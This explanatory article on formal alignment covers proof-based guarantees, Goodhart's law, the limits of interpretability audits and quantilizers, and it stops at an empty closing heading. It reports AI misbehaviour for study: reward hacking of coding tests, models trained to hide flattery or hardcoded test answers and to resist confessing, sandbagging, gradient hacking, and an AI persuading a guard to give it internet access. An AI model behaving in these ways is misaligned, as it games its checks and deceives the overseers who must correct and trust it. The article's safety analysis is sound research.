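# Formal alignment for superhuman AI: quantilizers, mathematical goals and davidad's proof-based designs

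## What formal alignment is

Formal alignment is a family of approaches to AI safety that express the claim that a system is safe as a mathematical statement and derive it from explicit assumptions. Most current safety work relies on testing instead. Developers train a model, try to make it misbehave, fix the problems they find and try again. The formal programmes are smaller and mostly theoretical. Their researchers work on online forums, in universities and, in one case, at a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and they do not all have the same goals for the mathematics.

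Alignment has no settled definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as creating or modifying an AI so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values. Casper and Mindermann add that in practice researchers work only on behaviour, because scientists mostly cannot yet say what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

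In this debate, a system is near-human if experts can still judge its plans and concepts, and superhuman if they no longer can. The distinction depends on the competence of the human judges, not on the system's test scores, so a system may be superhuman in one field and near-human in another. Interpretability is the work of finding out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Some alignment researchers think it may be enough for near-human systems, but that superhuman ones will need mathematically derived guarantees.

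### A guarantee and its assumptions

A formal guarantee consists of a claim, some assumptions, and a proof that carries the claim from the assumptions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose first author, David Dalrymple, goes by "davidad", mention a case small enough to work through in full. A self-driving car looks for pedestrians with two sensors, say a camera and a laser scanner. Assume that each sensor misses a given pedestrian with probability at most 1/n. Assume also that the misses are independent, so that a failure of the camera makes a failure of the scanner neither more nor less likely. The claim is that both sensors miss the same pedestrian with probability at most 1/n². The proof takes one line, since the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities:

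P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(scanner misses) ≤ 1/n × 1/n = 1/n².

With n at 1,000, the car overlooks at most one pedestrian in a million.

Now suppose that both sensors miss pedestrians only in fog thick enough to blind them both. Each sensor still misses only one pedestrian in 1,000, so the first assumption holds, but they miss the same people. The car therefore overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, a thousand times as many as the guarantee allowed. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car because the sensors' failures aren't independent. The first assumption alone implies only that the rate of joint failure is between zero and 1/n.

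Evidence from testing also depends on assumptions, which people tend not to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. (That "probably" is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one.) The inference may stop holding once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A formal guarantee has the same weakness, but its assumptions are written down, so a critic can examine them one at a time.

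The calculation can also include doubt about an assumption. Suppose a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the AI behaves safely in the model for n steps, then, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, it should behave safely in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 14% over 20,000. The true probability may be much higher. But somebody has to estimate ε from data or judgement, because the proof does not supply it.

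Every such claim also needs a specification. Casper and Mindermann describe this as a specific definition of desired system behaviour, and in formal work the definition is mathematical. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Proof helps with verification. In the car example, the specification requires at least one sensor to register the pedestrian. A car with perfect sensors and no brakes would meet that specification, but the pedestrian needs the car to stop.

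Dalrymple and colleagues justify the effort of formal alignment by pointing to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because loads and steel behave much the same way from one bridge to the next, and nobody has yet shown that a comparable theory is possible for an AI acting among people, markets and other AIs.

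### Goodhart's law

Specifications are hard to write largely because of Goodhart's law: a measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop matching the goal when something optimises the measure hard. Casper and Mindermann describe a documented case from 2025 in which automatic tests scored an AI system's answers to programming problems. The system looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and found programs that passed the tests without solving the problems.

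Tests are a decent stand-in for working code as long as writing working code is the only way of passing them that the system can find. A stronger search turns up other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts this in symbols, with r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy, the score that training actually uses. The proxy gap is the difference:

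Δ = r* − r̃.

In the coding case, let r̃ be the share of tests passed and let r* be 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. An honest solution scores 1 on both, so the gap is zero. The hacked solution has r̃ = 1 and r* = 0, a gap of −1, but a training process that uses only r̃ rewards both solutions equally. Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with real quality. Further optimisation moves the system towards unfamiliar outputs, where the score depends mostly on superficial marks of quality.

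If a proxy score is the true value plus an error, the harm from optimising it depends on how common large errors are. When they are rare compared with large true values, the highest-scoring options are still mostly good. As they become more common, more of the top options rank highly because of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weaker result, in which more optimisation achieves nothing, from a stronger one, in which the average true value of the selected options falls as the selection tightens.

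*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports a shared finding that the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. That makes Goodhart's law a natural subject for mathematics, because a proof about the proxy and the pressure doesn't need a theory of the machine's motives.

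### Changing concepts

A measure also has to be stated in some set of concepts, and the set an AI uses to describe the world, called its ontology, can change. A system that learns may replace its ontology, as scientists do, because other concepts predict better. Many eighteenth-century chemists treated heat as a fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. A machine might start with their chemistry and the goal of collecting as much caloric as possible. Once it learned modern physics, its description of the world would contain moving molecules and no caloric. Some of the old claims about caloric hold for energy and others for entropy, and the original goal wouldn't determine whether the machine should then collect energy, collect entropy or stop.

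A specification for an advanced AI runs the same risk. It might define "person" or "harm" by pointing to items in one model of the world, and a later, more accurate model may contain nothing that matches those items exactly. The proof would then apply to a model that the system no longer uses. This problem is an old one in the field. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has separate sections on realistic world-models and value specification.

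### Where the mathematics can enter

Mathematics can be applied to how hard an AI optimises, what it aims at, or which of its outputs take effect. A coding agent described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) can illustrate all three. The agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective is based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the grid it already had, and if it acts at random, it would need unusual luck even to get a change accepted. The danger comes from an agent that is extremely good at pursuing an imperfect objective.

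Their paper turns this into a theorem. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people really want. Limiting the agent's capability to the right level averts the catastrophe and still produces something of value. The theorem assumes that optimising an arbitrary objective almost always leaves the world close to worthless, and much worse than if the agent had acted at random. Marklund and colleagues give reasons for this (a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable), but the result depends heavily on it, and someone who rejects the assumption can accept the proof without being alarmed by it.

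The first programme limits the pressure directly. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a trusted range instead of taking the best action it can find. On the grid, it would choose among the better changes that a competent engineer might have proposed, not a brilliant but bizarre change that no engineer would have thought of.

Other researchers accept unlimited optimisation and try to specify a goal that would be safe to optimise that hard. They want a formal goal, which is one written entirely in mathematics, with no human concepts left for the AI to interpret. The main example is Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). Similar proposals include June Ku's metaethical AI and Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA. For the grid agent, this would mean replacing the count of outages with an objective that captures what people want from the grid and from everything else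 the agent might disturb.

Another approach leaves the agent's goals and internals as they are and checks its outputs. For example, a change to the grid's software would go live only with a proof that, according to a world model of the grid, the change keeps the grid within stated limits. Davidad's Open Agency Architecture and its successor at ARIA, Safeguarded AI, take this approach, as do other guaranteed safe AI designs, including one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. When a full proof isn't feasible, some proposals bound or estimate the probability of harm instead. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI that produced the output.

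Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world, supplies mathematics to approaches under more than one of these headings. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, cite Kosoy's work among the tools for modelling people whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. Such a model allows a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to cover each one.

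### The name

The phrase "formal alignment" has had more than one meaning. Gordon Seidoh Worley's series of posts, *Formal Alignment*, was about stating alignment so precisely that one could verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism achieves it. The simplest such statement requires the AI to rank one option at least as high as another whenever a human does. Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, considered statements of this kind too limited, partly because they assume tidy human preferences, and moved on to a more philosophical one. This work aimed to define the problem and did not propose a design for a safe machine.

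Leake appears to have been the first to group actual proposals under the name "formal alignment". Leake uses it to mean designing a formal goal that leads to good outcomes when pursued, and then building an AI that pursues it. Orthogonal, the research organisation where Leake worked on QACI, described its plan in the same two steps. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* uses the more exact phrase "formal-goal alignment". The proposals in Leake's original list all concern what the AI should aim at.

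The wider sense, which includes quantilizers and checks on outputs, covers programmes with different standards of success. Leake wants a goal that stays good however capable the system pursuing it becomes. A quantilizer's designer wants to keep expected harm within a multiple of the harm that ordinary, trusted behaviour would do. Dalrymple and colleagues want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and the bound they seek could hold even if nobody would endorse the AI's own goals. Such an AI would not be aligned by Leake's definition. Casper and Mindermann use a separate term, control, for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed.

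## Why interpretability may suffice near human level but not above it

If people could read a network's aims and plans from its internals, they would have much less need for theorems about its behaviour. The value of formal alignment therefore depends partly on how much interpretability can reveal.

The argument that interpretability works near human level and fails above it has no standard statement. Parts of it appear in the comments under a post by NicholasKross (2023), *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*. The post warned that interpretability research does harm when it makes AI more capable without making it better aligned. Some of the commenters took up a more basic question, which was whether such research can make a powerful system safe at all. With a few considerations from elsewhere in the field, their comments yield this argument:

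1. Experts can judge the plans and concepts of a near-human system, so they can recognise its bad decisions and, with good tools, find the parts of the network that cause them.
2. Removing those parts makes the system safer, but each further removal helps less, and the improvement stops near the best behaviour that the network already contains.
3. A superhuman system needs better decisions than that, and experts can no longer judge its plans or recognise all its concepts.
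4. Developers can't be sure in advance how capable a system will be, so a safety method has to work on systems stronger than they expected.
5. Superhuman systems therefore need guarantees that people state and derive in mathematics.

The commenters argued that interpretability has diminishing returns and doubted that its tools would work on highly capable systems. None drew the conclusion about mathematics or pointed to a formal proposal.

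### Diminishing returns and the chess example

A neural network consists of many simple computing units called neurons. One commenter suggested that researchers could remove a cluster of neurons they find behind some bad behaviour, but listed difficulties with this approach. The damaged network may behave badly in new ways unless it is retrained, and retraining may grow the cluster back. Repeated searching and removal also selects for both clusters that behave well and clusters that the search can't detect.

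Another commenter replied that this kind of repair has roughly exponentially diminishing returns. For example, if a network has learned to predict the moves in a collection of human chess games, it is probably not too hard to make it play near the 90th percentile of those players, but almost nothing will make it play as well as Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The few most important neurons account for most of the possible gain, and the others matter progressively less. The commenter expected the same pattern for all sorts of properties, including the moral quality of decisions.

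A simple model shows why there would be a ceiling. Suppose the first repair improves the network's play by an amount a, and each later repair achieves a fraction r of the one before, with r below 1. After k repairs the total gain is

a + ar + ar² + … + arᵏ⁻¹ = a(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r),

which never exceeds a/(1 − r). If r is one half, ten repairs deliver 99.9% of the available improvement and a thousand more add almost nothing.

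The commenter also mentioned filtering the AI's outputs. In theory, filtering has no fixed limit on the quality it can reach, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply. If the quality of a network's decisions follows a bell curve and an overseer can rank them perfectly, getting one decision at least three standard deviations above the average takes about 740 attempts. Four standard deviations take about 32,000, and five take about 3.5 million.

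There is little direct evidence. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a small independent experiment, found that steering a model's most influential neurons reliably shifts its behaviour and can transfer factual associations, but that the effects level off. This happened because of nonlinearity and normalisation inside the network, so the result doesn't test whether lower-ranked neurons matter less.

The chess example is also limited because it concerns a network that imitates people. The games it learned from limit its skill. Developers also train AI systems by rewarding success at a task, which can give the systems skills no human has. The conduct of such a system might still be limited to human level if its only examples of good conduct come from people.

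Whether such a ceiling matters depends on what safety requires. A safe AI may only have to avoid a list of terrible acts, whereas a chess player has to beat its opponent. A system that behaved like a conscientious person might manage that. Near human level this seems a reasonable standard, since societies already trust such people with dangerous jobs. A superhuman system would face choices without human precedent, and its mistakes could have far larger effects. The ceiling is a problem only if ordinary human decency would not be enough in those conditions.

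The commenter who proposed removing neurons also argued that a bad cluster has to give up some performance to escape detection, and that a very small cluster can't do much. Several different detectors would force it to give up more. This is plausible when the harmful behaviour needs a lot of computation of its own. But a tendency to lie may need little, because it draws on abilities that are also useful and that nobody would remove, such as planning and predicting what a listener will believe.

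One later commenter was unsure whether interpretability could ever detect deception in highly capable AIs, but saw promising uses for it at low capability. These included catching early attempts at gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, and designing an aligned low-capability AI that people could trust to scale well.

### Reading a network

Researchers have to find the bad parts of a network before they can remove them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is optimistic about this in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He argues that talking to a model is a poor way to find deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. A dishonest model can easily give a reassuring answer, but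 disguising the computation behind that answer should be harder.

The early work was on image recognition, where researchers found single neurons that responded to wheels or to cars. Language models were less obliging. Most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A tool called a sparse autoencoder deals with it by looking for combinations of neurons. It takes the network's activity at one point, a long list of numbers x, and approximates it as a weighted sum:

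x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present for a given input. There are usually many more features than neurons, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero, so the few active features can serve as a readable summary. Anthropic's researchers found features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

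They have also traced how features combine. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its feature for Dallas triggers its feature for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. An inspector who could trace every decision this way would know a lot about why the model acts as it does.

Coverage is still poor. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, Anthropic had found about 3%. The weighted sum is also only approximate, and the tool can't show what the approximation leaves out.

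Amodei nonetheless said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates such AI might come years before the scan.

### What audits find and miss

Researchers test these tools with auditing games. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward and hide that it did so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Amodei describes what appears to be the same exercise and says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

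A single model with a single flaw can't support much of a conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built a larger test called *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights are public, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some copies learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from documents that described it. Each copy then had one of two kinds of training against confessing, which made 56 models in total.

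The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average results over all the models:

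| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the investigator with ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Makes the target continue an answer from a chosen opening | 51.6% |
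| Honesty steering | Pushes the target's internal activity in a direction linked to honesty | 22.3% |

The "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts and runs the target on each one. The three most successful tools all used a helper, and none of them examined the target's internals.

Five tools operated on the target model's internals. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, averaging 46.9% against 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference with models that had the same concealment training but had learned from conversations. The stronger concealment training explicitly penalised confessions, and on those models using the internal tools was slightly worse than using none, by 3.5 percentage points for one way of learning and 3.8 for the other.

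An average can hide cases where interpretability tools helped. The investigator found that one model opposed AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. But the investigator succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that used a helper and didn't use the model's internals.

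The investigator also had trouble using the evidence it had. One model had learned to hardcode the answers to programming tests when the problem was impossible. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for hardcoded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases in which a tool produced relevant evidence and the investigator failed to form the right hypothesis.

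These results are hard to generalize to advanced systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same clues. On the other hand, training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, so flaws implanted this way may be easier to find than flaws that ordinary training spreads through the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of game and cautions that nobody knows whether tools that work on implanted behaviours also work on natural ones.

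These results still count against the claim that interpretability suffices near human level. The hidden behaviours were simple enough to describe in a sentence, and experts could easily have judged any of them. The investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, but even with its best tool it failed in about four runs out of ten.

A clean result from an audit like this should change an overseer's mind only moderately. Suppose that the overseer gives a model a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and that the audit catches a share d of such models and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result is

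0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

With d at 58%, the success rate of the best tool, the probability falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Bringing it below one in 1,000 would require an audit that catches more than 99% of dangerous models. Proving that a model contains nothing dangerous is especially hard for a method that explains only part of the network, since the dangerous part may be in the rest.

Interpretability could still be useful as one layer among several. If two audits each catch half of the dangerous models and their failures are independent, together they catch three quarters. As with the self-driving car's two sensors, this depends on independence, which the experiment gives reason to doubt. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage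 points. The models seem to have been hard for all the tools for the same reason.

### Plans and concepts that experts cannot judge

Better tools might fix much of this for near-human systems. The argument against relying on them above human level is that people have to be able to understand the interpretation. A researcher, or an AI assisting one, looks at what activates a feature and gives it a name. If a superhuman system uses concepts with no human counterpart, any name will be somewhat wrong, and the errors may matter most in unfamiliar situations, where people most need the explanation.

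Networks certainly find methods of their own. Some researchers trained a small network to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, as a clock does with hours. The network didn't learn to carry digits. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Nobody had designed that method, but the researchers could work it out because it consists of school trigonometry. The case shows that a network may solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way, but not that the solution will be beyond human understanding. It remains a conjecture that superhuman systems will have concepts humans can't understand. Training may instead favour internal representations that are easy to read, because different parts of a network have to use one another's results.

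Judging an AI's plans is a separate problem that perfect labels wouldn't solve. Suppose a tool correctly named every concept in an AI's plan for reforming a country's banking system. Economists could follow each step and still be unable to tell whether the plan would lead to prosperity or a crash. The tool might reveal a crash that the AI had considered and intended, but it couldn't find one that was a side effect the AI had never represented. People can learn from the results of small, reversible plans, but that doesn't help with a catastrophe.

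Lie detection may be more robust because it only requires comparing what a system asserts with what it internally treats as true. An overseer can do this without understanding why the system's plan works. If superhuman systems represent truth roughly as current ones do, a lie detector could keep working after people can no longer evaluate plans. Nobody can test that assumption on superhuman systems today.

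### Systems stronger than expected

Alignment researchers call a method robust to scale if it still works when the system turns out more capable than its designers planned for. An inspection that works up to some level of capability protects people only if they know the system is below that level.

Developers may not be able to tell from test scores whether a model is still near human level. A model that has learned to imitate human writing will produce a mediocre essay when the context calls for one, even if it could do much better. A model may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game on this in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Underestimating a model in this way would be dangerous, because developers would treat a superhuman system as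 a near-human one and trust the wrong tools.

If capability grows in small steps, it seems reasonable for people to use the last generation of models they trust to inspect the next, so that the tools only have to carry over by one generation at a time. But the risk accumulates. If each handover preserves trustworthiness with probability 98%, independently of the others, the probability that 20 handovers in a row all preserve it is only about 67%. Developers would also need evidence for the 98% figure, and they can measure it only at capability levels where a failure is harmless.

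Interpretability might help by predicting how the next generation of AI systems will behave. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argued that it had so far mostly explained behaviour after the fact and had shown little use for prediction. The researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with assessing a young science this way, replying that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Both can be right, since a lack of successful predictions by 2023 is weak evidence about what the field will eventually achieve. It does mean that anyone who relies on interpretability for the step above human level is relying on discoveries that nobody has yet made.

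### Better tools from better models

Ngo's hope is more plausible if AI does the research. Thousands of AI inspectors might be able to handle a network too large for human ones, and they would improve along with the systems they inspect. Interpretability might then suffice above human level as well as near it. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, adding a model that wrote prompts turned three nearly useless tools into the three best. The researchers suggest that agents may find it easier to use tools well as they become more capable.

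When researchers rely on another AI to explain a model, the explanation can be plausible but false. An activation oracle, for instance, learns to produce answers about a network's activity. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes how such an answer could describe a model as reasoning about being evaluated when its activity encodes nothing of the kind. Researchers can catch such errors when they have another way to find out the truth, but with a superhuman system they often wouldn't have one.

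A commenter on *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* added that people should be more suspicious of tools that an AI provides than of tools that existed before it. The commenter also warned that interpretability tools can make an AI more persuasive. When an AI tries to persuade a human guard to connect it to the internet, a guard who can't check its statements may dismiss them all as possible fabrications. A guard with an interpretability tool may believe the statements that the tool confirms. If the tool is accurate, this is a problem only when true statements can mislead, but if the AI can fool the tool, the guard would have been safer without it.

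Proofs have an advantage on this point. A small program can check a formal proof line by line, and the result doesn't depend on whether its author was honest. No comparable procedure exists for an explanation of a network in ordinary language. (The two fields also overlap, since some researchers try to build proofs out of interpretability results.)

### From the limits of interpretability to mathematics

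At least one formal programme, davidad's Open Agency Architecture, assumes that interpretability will fail. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains the architecture, the plan assumes that reverse-engineering an arbitrary model will not be feasible and that building an understandable world model step by step would be easier. It also assumes that training on human feedback won't align language models, though davidad has since become more hopeful about them.

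But the argument that superhuman systems need mathematical guarantees because interpretability is not enough also assumes that no other approach would be enough and that the guarantees are obtainable. The audits cast doubt on the first assumption, because their best results came from clever questioning, which is neither interpretability nor mathematics. Questioning may well fail above human level too. In that case people could decline to build such systems, or could use near-human AIs to look for methods that nobody has thought of yet. The commenter with the chess example instead proposed defining good behaviours and helping the AI develop new abilities for pursuing them, which needs some kind of specification, though not necessarily a mathematical one.

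Some of the difficulties with superhuman systems reappear when people try to obtain the guarantees. Under davidad's plan nobody has to understand the AI, but people do have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification rules out what they fear, using words such as "human" that are hard to define formally. The economists who couldn't evaluate the AI's banking reform would have to approve a model of the banking system that was good enough to evaluate it for them. That may be easier, because they could test parts of the model separately, compare it with past crises and argue about it in public for years, and the model wouldn't be trying to deceive them. Much of the case for this kind of formal alignment depends on the model being easier to evaluate than the AI's proposals, which is a judgement about feasibility rather than something a theorem establishes.

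A theorem that covers every output an AI could produce holds however capable the AI is, whereas an audit that worked on one model may fail on its successor. But the theorem's assumptions may not hold as the AI becomes more capable. People would estimate ε, the world model's chance of error at each step, from experience with ordinary actions. A more capable AI searches more widely and may settle on unusual actions for which the world model is wrong, either because it is looking for errors or because the errors make those actions score well. If ε rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps would fall from about 90% to about 37%.

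## Quantilizers: limiting how hard an AI optimises

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. The trusted distribution, called the base distribution and written γ, might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. Drawing from this distribution keeps the agent near familiar actions while it uses the utility function to favour effective ones.

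MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the purpose of quantilizers with an AI meant to cure cancer. If the AI's goal is badly written, spreading another fatal illness might score highly because it would reduce cancer deaths. But if that strategy has very low probability under γ, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however high the score.

### The procedure

A designer first chooses γ and q. For each decision, the agent then does the following:

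1. It estimates the expected utility of each available action.
2. It ranks the actions from best to worst.
3. It goes down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities until they reach q.
4. It picks one action from that group at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

If the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts only the part of its probability that fits. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it behaves increasingly like a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

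Take the agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, and suppose that its score depends on the number of reported outages. In this invented example, a human engineer would choose among five changes with the probabilities shown:

| Change | Expected utility | Base probability | Probability with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off outage reporting | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Reroute power around a failing substation | 80 | 3.99% | 39.9% |
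| Replace a slow routine | 60 | 16% | 60% |
| Apply a standard patch | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| Change nothing | 20 | 30% | 0 |

A maximiser would switch off the outage reports every time. The quantilizer does so once in a thousand decisions, and its average score is 68, compared with 39 for the engineer.

MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer could build a powerful maximiser and let it do the job, since that is also good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this if γ gives such delegation a very low probability.

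### The bound and its proof

The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. For an action wholly inside the top group, Q(a) = γ(a)/q. For one that fits only partly, Q(a) is smaller than this, and for all other actions it is zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm an action does in ways that the utility function ignores. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

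E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = (1/q) E_γ[c].

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Nobody has to know what c is, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost. In the grid example, the probability of switching off the reports rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the full factor of ten.

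Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher expected utility under the same restriction, which is to keep the expected cost at most 1/q times its base value, whatever the cost function. One possible cost function assigns 1 to a single action and zero to all the others, so the rule can't make that action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. The same cap applies to every action. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility these caps allow by raising the best action's probability to its cap, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

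Under Taylor's assumptions, discarding the very highest-scoring actions too lowers the expected utility and doesn't improve the bound. Those actions are the most suspicious, but the hidden cost could be anywhere in the distribution. Discarding them can make sense for someone who knows that the utility function's errors grow quickly near the top.

The guarantee depends entirely on the base distribution γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform, meaning it gives every option equal probability. This agent's expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of choosing at random, but there is no particular reason to think that choosing at random is safe.

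### Plans that people would almost never think of

If one base action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes a catastrophic action with probability at most one in ten thousand. People might accept that risk for a few important decisions.

But q also limits what the quantilizer can achieve. Suppose we want a plan, perhaps for curing a disease, that is so clever that the base distribution produces it with probability one in a billion. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks it at most once in ten million attempts. To pick it most of the time, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is then a billion times one in a million, or 1,000, which gives no information because every probability is at most 1.

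In general, if good enough plans have a total base probability p, then q has to be about p, and the risk is at most the base rate of catastrophe divided by p. To keep the risk below one in 10,000, catastrophes must be at least 10,000 times rarer in the base distribution than good enough plans. For the one-in-a-billion cure, that means a catastrophe rate of at most one in ten trillion. Observation alone couldn't establish such a rate, since it would take around 30 trillion harmless examples to be 95% confident of it.

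This is the main obstacle to using quantilizers for superhuman work. The bound is a worst case, and the real risk could be far lower if catastrophic plans tend to have low scores. But Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect the opposite, since a strange plan that exploits an error in the utility function will rank near the top. The method is more convincing for tasks where people already succeed fairly often and the aim is to match their best attempts.

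### Many decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to one decision. If an agent makes 20 separate choices with q = 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely.

This matters when individually harmless actions combine to cause harm. Imagine a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trading program could choose its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the complete sequence could be 2 to the power of a million times as likely.

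Adding up the costs of the separate trades would miss this danger. Kosoy has extended quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that costs at different steps are independent, which is not true of the trading program. Under that assumption, finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

Quantilizing once, over whole plans, is safer but lowers performance. Suppose a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly, for an average score of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats the numbers separately picks both from the range 0.875 to 1. It scores 1.875 on average, but expected harm can rise by a factor of 8 × 8 = 64. A quantilizer with the same q that ranks whole pairs picks from those that add up to at least 1.5. It scores about 1.67 on average, and expected harm rises by a factor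 of at most 8.

The loss grows over long plans. To keep the total factor to 10 across 20 steps, an agent can discard only the worst 11% of options at each step, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1. An agent that discards so few options will hardly differ from the people it imitates on most steps. A whole plan must also include a response to everything that might happen along the way, and the next plan brings another factor of 1/q.

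### When to quantilize

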